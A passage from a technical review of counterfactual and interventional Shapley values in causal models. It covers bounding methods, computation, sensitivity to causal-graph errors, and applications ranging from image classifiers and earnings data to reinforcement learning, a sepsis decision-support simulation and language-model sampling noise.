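If X had been 0, M would still have been 1 with probability at most 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. If M had been 0, Y would still have been 1 with probability at most 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The probability that Y would have been 1 if X had been 0 is therefore between 0 and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, so the probability that Y depended on X is between 0.375 and 1. If we did not know M, the range would be 0.32 to 1.

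The paper assumes independent noise terms and a complete record, so we can bound the two links separately. It proves that all the links can then take their extreme values together in one SCM. If raising a cause never lowers its effect, the answer is exactly the lower bound, 0.375. When variables have more than two levels, this assumption still leaves a range because it doesn't determine how far a variable would have fallen. In one network with two three-level variables between cause and outcome, the assumption narrows the range from 0.2–1 to 0.2–0.45.

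In more complicated graphs, the same unknown can enter a calculation several times. In another of the paper's examples, an intervention turns B into a fair coin, and the outcome occurs when B equals C. We don't know how often C would be 1, but B would match it half the time regardless. If we mistakenly chose separate distributions for C when B = 0 and when B = 1, we would conclude that the outcome's probability could be anything from 0 to 1. A Shapley value combines many coalitions that depend on the same equations, so bounding each v(S) separately and then combining the bounds could likewise give a range that is much too wide.

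Lee and colleagues avoid this by searching over complete SCMs. They train two neural causal models, which are SCMs with neural networks as equations. Both must follow the given causal graph and reproduce the available data. One is trained to minimize the feature's counterfactual Shapley value, and the other to maximize it. On small binary models, where exact formulas exist, the resulting ranges match the formulas.

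This search takes a lot of computation because the quantity to minimise or maximise differs for each feature and individual. Bounding ten features for one applicant takes 20 optimisations, and the next applicant generally needs another 20. Training can also stop before it reaches the true extremes. The reported range is then too narrow and may exclude the correct value. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is computationally and statistically difficult, and that its scalability needs more work.

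### Computing interventional values

Interventional values are easier to estimate because they are often identifiable, meaning that observational data and a causal graph are enough to determine them. In the salary model of Parafita and colleagues, we can find what the average salary would be if everyone had a degree by taking the average salary of degree holders at each age, then averaging those averages over the ages of all employees. Jung and colleagues prove that all the required averages are identifiable if no chain of hidden common causes connects a feature to one of its direct effects. Witter and colleagues prove that checking each feature on its own is enough, so ten features require ten checks instead of one for each of the 1,024 coalitions.

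Deriving and fitting a separate formula for every coalition would still be a lot of work. Parafita and colleagues instead train one SCM on the data and use it to simulate the intervention for each coalition. The trained equations may differ from the true ones, but if a value is identifiable, every SCM with the correct graph and observational distribution gives the same value.

Parafita and colleagues test this on simulated data with 100 features. Training takes 16 seconds. Explaining one individual with 1,000 random orders takes 26 minutes and 1 second. Storing coalition values that have already been computed reduces this to 25 minutes and 20 seconds, and a further shortcut reduces it to 21 minutes and 14 seconds. These times are for simple linear equations, and more complex models take longer.

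The shortcut works because some interventions make others redundant. In a chain A → B → Y, once we have set B, setting A can't affect Y, so v({A, B}) = v({B}). Witter and colleagues use this to compute exact interventional values by grouping the coalitions that must have equal values and evaluating each group only once. In a chain of ten features, only the coalition member closest to Y matters, so there are 11 groups, including the empty coalition, instead of 1,024 coalitions. If all ten features affect Y directly, as is usual when we explain a model that uses every feature, grouping doesn't reduce the number of evaluations.

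In Witter and colleagues' tests on 156 real datasets, the number of groups was often far below the maximum. When the computing budget covered every group, the error fell to the limits of machine precision. But they learned the causal graphs from the data and treated them as correct, so the tests measured the accuracy of the computation and did not check the accuracy of the graphs.

### What carries over to counterfactual values

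If we know the SCM, most of these shortcuts also work for counterfactual values. We can sample orders instead of going through all of them. We can also group coalitions, because if setting A is redundant once we have set B, it is redundant for every individual, not just on average. This is why v({course, income}) equals v({income}) in the loan example. Witter and colleagues' exact algorithm should therefore work for a counterfactual value function without changes to the grouping.

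Storing counterfactual values saves less computation than storing interventional ones. Everyone who took the course has the same interventional v({course}), so we can compute it once and reuse it. The counterfactual v({course}) also depends on the rest of the person's record, so we have to infer the noise again for each new record.

Training a single SCM and trusting its answers doesn't work for counterfactual values. The XOR model and the separate model fit the same data and can both follow a graph with an arrow from X1 to X2, yet they give X1 credits of 0.25 and 0. A trained model would output some number between these, depending on choices such as how the noise enters the networks, without any warning that the data don't determine it. Checking each feature on its own doesn't help either, because in the loan example both single-feature interventions are identifiable but the counterfactual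 values are not.

Li and colleagues have a fast estimator for counterfactual values, whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of actions. They simulate one counterfactual sequence of events for a random coalition and use the result to update the credit for every action. This works because their independence assumption already determines which SCM to use. Under a different assumption about the noise, the estimator would need different simulations and could give different credits.

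### When the causal graph is wrong

All of these calculations start from a causal graph, which usually comes from experts or from an algorithm that infers it from data. Suppose that the lender has no trial and doesn't know how the course and income are related. The same records fit at least four graphs, which give A's course different values:

| Assumed graph | Interventional value | Counterfactual value |
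|---|---|---|
| The course affects income | 0.125 | 0.167 to 0.25 |
| The course affects income, and a hidden cause may affect both | −0.0625 to 0.1875 | 0 to 0.25 |
| Income affects who takes the course | 0 | 0 |
| Only a hidden cause connects them | 0 | 0 |

If an arrow in the assumed causal graph is reversed, both kinds of value are wrong, and nothing in the output reveals the error. For example, if the course affects income but we assume that income affects the course, we get a counterfactual value of exactly zero instead of a range that starts at 0.167. Leaving out a hidden cause also makes the results look more certain than they are.

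Parafita and colleagues warn that their method is sensitive to errors in the graph, and Witter and colleagues leave this problem to future work. One of Jung and colleagues' estimators is robust to some errors in the fitted statistical models, but it still relies on a correct graph.

Michiels and colleagues measure the damage for their own method, using simulated gene data with a known network. They score how well the method finds the genes that drive the simulation, where 100 is a perfect ranking and 0 is a random one. With the correct graph, it scores 97.8. They then alter some of the arrows among the driving genes:

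| Change to the graph | 25% of arrows | 50% of arrows | 75% of arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| Reversed | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |
| False arrows added | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |

False arrows do little harm, probably because the data contain no relationship for them to represent, so the fitted model gives them almost no weight. The same should hold for interventional values computed from a learned SCM. In the separate model, for instance, adding an arrow from X1 to X2 leaves the interventional value of X1 at 0.

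The same false arrow affects counterfactual bounds differently. Without the arrow, X1 can't affect X2, and X1's counterfactual value is 0. With it, the XOR model is also possible, and the range widens to 0–0.25, even though X1 and X2 are unrelated in the data. The wider range still contains the true value, whereas removing a real arrow can produce a range that excludes it. Keeping the arrow is therefore safer for counterfactual bounds when experts are unsure whether one feature affects another.

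## What has been found in experiments and applications

Experimenters who write the causal model themselves know its noise and graph, so they avoid the data problems described in the previous section. Lee and colleagues take this approach to test counterfactual Shapley values on two sets of images and compare them with observational and interventional values.

### White zeros

The first set contains coloured handwritten digits. Hue and digit are strongly correlated in the model. A hidden factor also ties each digit to a level of colour saturation, which rises from none for 0 to full for 9, so every 0 is white whatever its hue setting.

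Lee and colleagues train two networks to recognise the digits. The standard network receives colour images, while the greyscale network removes the colour first. On 60,000 images from the model, the standard network is 100% accurate and the greyscale network is 99.4% accurate. When all hues shift halfway round the colour wheel, the standard network's accuracy drops to 18.1% and the greyscale network's stays at 99.4%. So we know before computing any attribution that only the standard network relies on hue. Hue should get credit for the standard network's predictions on coloured digits, but not on white zeros, and none for the greyscale network's predictions.

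As expected, observational values are identical for the two networks. These values use only combinations of hue and digit that occur in the data, and both networks identify the digit almost perfectly on those. Interventional values differ between the networks, but they also assign credit to hue for the standard network's predictions on white zeros, because setting the hue for the whole population recolours the other digits included in the average.

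To compute counterfactual values, we first infer from the image that its saturation is zero. A white image stays white under any hue, even after we change the digit, so hue doesn't affect the input and gets a value of exactly zero for any network. The zeros for white images therefore illustrate the admissibility theorem but don't test it. The zero for the greyscale network is less automatic, because two hues with the same saturation can differ in brightness after conversion to greyscale.

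These values come from the known model. Lee and colleagues then treat that model as unknown and compute bounds on the values from interventional data and the causal graph, using a diffusion model to generate the images. The bounds contain the true values, and for white zeros they always contain zero, but very wide bounds would do the same.

### Smiles and open mouths

The second experiment uses photographs of celebrities to test whether a smile explains the prediction "mouth open". In the causal model, half of all people smile. For 90% of people the mouth is open exactly when they smile, for 5% it is always closed, and for 5% it is always open. Lee and colleagues again train a standard and a robust classifier. They train the robust one on data reweighted to make smiles and open mouths independent, so using a smile as a clue does not improve its predictions. A smile should affect its predictions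 only by opening the mouth.

If the robust classifier always judged the mouth correctly, the model would give these values for the smile:

| Photograph | Interventional | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling, mouth open | 0.225 | 0.237 |
| Smiling, mouth closed | 0.225 | 0 |
| Not smiling, mouth open | −0.225 | 0 |
| Not smiling, mouth closed | −0.225 | −0.237 |

Observational and interventional values are equal here. Only counterfactual values depend on whether the mouth in the photograph is open. Someone who smiles with a closed mouth must be of the "always closed" type, so the smile made no difference.

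The first test photograph shows the actor Ryan Gosling smiling with his mouth closed. The smile's observational and interventional values are positive for both classifiers' predictions. Its counterfactual value is positive for the standard classifier but indistinguishable from zero for the robust one.

Lee and colleagues then take 20 photographs from each of the four classes in the table. For each photograph, they test at the 5% level whether the smile's value is positive, negative or indistinguishable from zero. The signs of the counterfactual values differ between the two classifiers in both classes where smile and mouth disagree (p < 0.001), but the signs of the other two kinds of value generally don't.

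Those two classes make up only 5% of the model's population. On the other 95% of photographs, the smile should still get credit under the robust classifier, because it probably opened or closed the mouth. Someone who only wants to know whether a classifier uses smiles could hold the mouth fixed and vary the smile. This tests the model and needs no abduction.

The experiment's method of keeping a person's noise fixed also has a problem. Each unit has a list of four photographs from the dataset, one for each combination of smile and mouth. Removing the smile means swapping in another photograph from the list, and the published equations don't require it to show the same person, so the counterfactual is partly about other faces. The p-value is evidence that the two classifiers get different signs under this model, but not that the model describes real faces.

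Lee and colleagues conclude that their values match human intuition better than the alternatives do, but the intuitions are their own, derived from equations they wrote. The agreement shows that the method works as it should when the model is right, and that the older values fail a condition most people would accept. It doesn't show whether the explanations help anyone understand a classifier, which would have to be tested with participants.

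The printed equations also fail to reproduce one of the smaller simulations, a chain of binary variables. Lee and colleagues report that the first cause in the chain gets a negative interventional value although the outcome is at its maximum. But with the fair coins they specify, the outcome has probability 0.75 with the cause and 0.5 without it, so the interventional value is +0.0625. The interventional value would be negative if the coin that decides how the cause works came up heads less than a third of the time. The counterfactual value is positive in either case.

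### Why one person's earnings changed

Outside such tests, most applications explain a change between two occasions, so the earlier occasion is a natural baseline. In *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes*, Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing (2022) ask why a person's earnings changed between two surveys. The cause may be a change in the person, such as more experience, or a change in how the labour market rewards the same characteristics. They therefore treat the earnings formula as a player alongside the inputs. The value of a coalition is the output when its members take their later form and everything else keeps its earlier form.

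If we treat all the inputs x as one player, the formula f gets

½ [ f₂(x₁) − f₁(x₁) ] + ½ [ f₂(x₂) − f₁(x₂) ],

where 1 and 2 mark the earlier and later survey. The term f₂(x₁) is what the unchanged person would have earned under the new formula. In a linear model, an input's credit is the change in its value times the average of its two coefficients.

Budhathoki and colleagues use data on 595 heads of household in the United States, surveyed in 1976 and 1982, and fit one linear regression of log earnings for each year. Average log earnings grew by about 9%. They attribute 76% of this growth to the change in the regression formula and 24% to changes in the inputs, mostly experience. They attribute none to education as an input because nobody's education changed.

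They defend the 76% by pointing out that the coefficient for white-collar work fell from 0.43 to 0.26. But a falling coefficient lowers predicted earnings, so it can't explain why the formula contributed to a rise. A general rise in pay, including any inflation left in the figures, would be a more natural explanation.

Another example in the paper is the person whose earnings rose most. This person worked 50 weeks instead of 40 and had six more years of experience, and the method attributes the rise mainly to those two changes. Actual earnings rose about eightfold. The 34% rise given in the paper is the rise in log earnings, from 6.2 to 8.3.

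Ten more weeks and six more years seem unlikely to account for that, and the regression may be flawed. Both regressions have an R² of about 0.99, which is implausibly high for earnings. The paper's linear formula has no intercept, and software usually measures the fit of such a regression against zero, so even predicting the same log earnings for everyone would give a high R². Without an intercept, the regression also has to use variables that hardly differ between people, such as weeks worked, to fit the general level of earnings. This makes their coefficients too large, which inflates the contribution attributed to ten extra weeks.

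On simulated data, where the true attributions are known, the estimates were accurate when the true formula was linear and varied much more when it was not. Budhathoki and colleagues also point out that the attributions depend on how often we make comparisons. Suppose someone's hourly pay doubles from 1 to 2, and later their hours triple from 1 to 3. If we explain each change separately, 1 of the total rise in earnings is attributed to pay and 4 to hours. If we compare only the start with the end, 2 is attributed to pay and 3 to hours.

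The case study applies a fitted formula to each person without inferring noise terms, so it leaves out any part of the person's earnings that the formula doesn't predict. An appendix describes a version with abduction, but the paper reports no experiment with it. That version treats the noise terms as the players and, like Strobl's method for individual patients, requires a record from which all of them can be recovered.

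### System metrics and outliers

Sharma and colleagues do keep the noise. Their value function sets inputs back to their values at an earlier time. They apply it to a system that matches advertisements to search queries. The outcome is the number of matched ads per query, which is roughly proportional to revenue. This number can change because people search for different things or because advertisers' demand changes.

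The total alone is hard to interpret. For example, suppose that 900 shopping queries match two ads each and 100 queries about animals match none, for an average of 1.8 ads per query. If the number of animal queries rises to 300, the average falls to 1.5, although nothing about shopping or advertisers has changed.

Sharma and colleagues model each category of query separately because the relation between queries, ad demand and matches is more stable within a category than overall. They learn these relations by fitting time-series models to six months of logs, assuming additive and independent noise. Dividing a change among categories requires few assumptions, since the log records each category's figures, but dividing it between queries and demand within a category requires the fitted equations.

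The paper reports that, on simulated data, its attributions were significantly more accurate than ordinary Shapley values and do-Shapley values. For the real system, the researchers explain five unusual days in November and December 2021 and compare the results with outside events, including Cheetah Day, an annual day for cheetah conservation. The attributions also sum to the observed change, which is evidence that the noise had a similar effect on both days. But a wrong division among the inputs could have the same sum, so the only check on the division is the match with outside events, which is informal.

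Sharma and colleagues also report a finding relevant to the choice of value function. In root-cause analysis of outliers, where the noise terms are the players, comparing a variable with what is expected given its direct causes finds root causes more effectively than comparing it with its overall distribution. For example, a server that is slow because of heavy traffic is not considered anomalous, since the traffic explains its slowness.

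### Credit for an agent's actions

In reinforcement learning, a simulator can replay an episode with different actions, so researchers don't have to guess the equations. Li and colleagues use such replays to train agents. They define the value of a set of actions as the actual total reward minus the total reward in a replay where the agent replaces those actions with newly chosen ones. The agent then learns from each action's Shapley value instead of its immediate reward. They prove that this leaves the best policy unchanged.

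The experiments compare the method with PPO and REINFORCE, two standard training algorithms, and eight other ways of assigning credit. The clearest test compares it only with PPO and REINFORCE, in a 100-step environment where only the first action affects the final reward. The right first action adds 1 to that reward on average, but every reward includes random noise with a standard deviation of 10. The new method learned the right action in all 1,000 runs, compared with about 58% of runs for REINFORCE and 5% for PPO.

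The advantage depends on the noise. In another environment, several rivals did as well or better when rewards had no noise, but the new method did better when the noise had a standard deviation of 3. In a third, the agent must resist a small immediate reward at every step to reach a larger one at the end. The performance of all the rivals collapsed by the time the chain reached 15 steps. The new method could handle longer chains, but only when combined with a scheme that replays the episodes with the most important actions, and its performance also deteriorated as the chain grew. It used fewer episodes than its rivals there but not less simulation in total, because it needed 16 replays per episode. All of these environments are tiny, and Li and colleagues leave larger games to future work.

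In a puzzle where an agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in 13 steps, the credit each step gets depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is random actions, every step gets nearly equal credit, because one mistake anywhere spoils the solution. If the baseline is an agent that walks straight towards the goal and ignores walls, the steps after the door get almost no credit, since that agent would have taken them anyway. The credit goes to fetching the key, opening the door and the moves in the first room that the baseline agent would not make.

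The treatment of noise causes problems for explaining a single episode. Li and colleagues introduce their method with a game in which the first action leads to a "skill" path or a "luck" path. The last action decides the reward on the skill path, while a coin flip alone decides it on the luck path. They say the last action on the luck path correctly gets zero credit.

This is true on average, but not for each episode. Under their independence assumption, the replay flips the coin again if the action differs. Take an agent that acts at random and wins on the luck path. Replacing its last action by another random one changes the action half the time, and a new flip then loses half the time. The same reasoning for the other sets of actions gives these values:

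| Episode that ended in a win | First action | Last action |
|---|---|---|
| Skill path | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Luck path, new flip if the action changes | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Luck path, same flip for both actions | 0.25 | 0 |

A loss on the luck path gives the last action a value of −0.1875, so wins and losses cancel during training. But someone who used these values to explain why this agent won would wrongly conclude that its irrelevant last action helped. Both rules for the coin produce the same rewards with the same probabilities.

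### When several agents act

An action can also matter because of how others respond to it. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, simulate the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with an AI that recommends treatments and a clinician who can override them. In one simulated case the treatment fails. They estimate that it would have succeeded with probability 0.82 if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10.

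The override's effect on the chance of success has two parts. One passes through the later decisions of the clinician and the AI, and the other through the patient's condition. To isolate the first part, the later decisions are set to what they would have been after the override, without applying the override itself. This raises the chance of success by 0.374. The remaining 0.446 is attributed to the path through the patient's condition.

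Shapley values then divide the 0.374 between the clinician and the AI. The value of a set of agents is the change in the outcome when those agents make the decisions they would have made after the override, while the others repeat their actual decisions. The AI gets the larger share. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using this to assign blame. A clinician who could not have foreseen how the AI would respond should, they suggest, bear 73.5% of the blame for not overriding it rather than all of it.

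The analysis was repeated for 8,728 alternative actions in 600 failed treatments. Each action would have changed the outcome with probability at least 0.8. The simpler method, measuring each agent's effect separately, gives effects whose sum differs from the total by up to 95%, whereas Shapley values always add up to the total. As the simulated clinician trusts the AI more and overrides it less, the clinician's share falls, reaching zero under complete trust. This is expected, but there is no independent measure of the correct shares.

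In a second experiment, a language model acts as a planner and instructs two actors to deliver objects in a grid. When the researchers force one actor to pick up a green object instead of a pink one, the planner sends that actor to the green destination. The actor still gets all the credit and the planner gets none, because the planner can affect the grid only through the actor. If the actor's moves are held fixed, the new instruction has no effect, and if they change, the calculation has already set them to what they would have been. An agent that acts only by giving orders therefore gets no credit under this value function, even when its orders affect the outcome.

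Triantafyllou and colleagues must also choose how noise enters the equations. They assume *noise monotonicity*, under which each variable moves in one direction along some ordering of its values as its noise term increases. Like Li and colleagues' independence assumption, this assumption restricts only the counterfactuals.

### Texts from a language model

A language model's output also depends on chance. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and a sampling program uses those probabilities to pick one at random. If we delete a sentence from the prompt and generate the text again, the new text may differ because of the deletion or because the program happened to pick different tokens.

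To separate the two, we have to write the random choice as an equation with a noise term. One way is the Gumbel-max rule. For every token k, the program draws a number U_k evenly between 0 and 1 and computes

G_k = −ln(−ln U_k).

It then picks the token with the largest value of ln p_k + G_k, where p_k is the token's probability. This selects each token with probability p_k.

We can now compute a counterfactual in three steps. The first, abduction, recovers the noise, which is trivial if the operator has stored the random numbers. If we have only the text, we sample from the noise values under which each of its tokens would have been picked. Second, we change the prompt or replace the model with another that uses the same tokens. Third, we compute the new probabilities, add the old noise and pick the largest sum, one token after another. If the change leaves all the probabilities the same,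 this reproduces the original text exactly, which a fresh sample usually would not.

Suppose a chatbot gives one-word answers. With the full prompt, the probabilities are 0.5 for "yes", 0.25 for "maybe" and 0.25 for "no". With one sentence removed from the prompt, they are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The chatbot answered "yes" to the full prompt, and we want to know what it would have answered without the sentence.

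We can also replace the Gumbel-max rule with a simpler one. Divide the line from 0 to 1 into segments as long as the probabilities, draw a single random number and pick the word whose segment contains it. The result then depends on the order of the segments:

| Treatment of the noise | "yes" | "maybe" | "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh sample | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Same Gumbel noise | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
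| Same single number, order "yes", "maybe", "no" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Same single number, order "maybe", "yes", "no" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Let Y be 1 if the answer is "yes", and let the sentence be the only player, with its deletion as the baseline. Its counterfactual value is the probability that deleting it would have changed the answer, which is 0.5 in each of the last three rows. Fresh sampling gives 0.75. The extra 0.25 comes from chance in the new sample. Even if the sentence had no effect on the probabilities, a fresh sample would differ from "yes" half the time, so the sentence would get a credit of 0.5, whereas reusing the noise would give it 0.

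The last three rows differ in what would have replaced "yes". When we explain why the answer was not "no", the sentence gets 0.4, 0 or 0.5, depending on the row. We can't determine which is right from the chatbot's outputs, however many we collect, because all the rules give the same probabilities for every prompt.

Further assumptions may not help. Triantafyllou and colleagues mention an alternative to their own assumption, *counterfactual stability*, which they credit to Oberst and Sontag. Under this assumption, another word can replace the observed one only if its probability has risen relative to that of the observed word. The Gumbel-max rule always satisfies this condition, but both versions of the single-number rule also satisfy it in this example.

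Unlike a patient, a language model has a sampling rule that is a program, so the operator can look it up. Using the real rule is the obvious choice for working out what this particular system would have produced. But an explanation that changes with the order of the vocabulary is hard to defend to a user, because reordering the vocabulary would change nothing else for them.

We can avoid the noise by explaining the probability of "yes" instead of the answer. The probability is a deterministic function of the prompt, and deleting the sentence lowers it by 0.25. This drop measures how strongly the sentence favoured the answer, but not whether the answer would have been different without it.

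Longer texts are more difficult because once one token differs, the model computes all later probabilities from different preceding text. If the new version has one extra word, the noise that helped select a verb in the original may now apply to the noun before it. We can still do the calculation, but it is less clear that the old noise represents anything about the original text worth preserving.

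The replay rule of Li and colleagues reuses noise only when the situation matches, and for a language model the situation includes the whole prompt. Any change to the prompt would therefore require new noise from the first token on, so the counterfactual text would be just another fresh sample.
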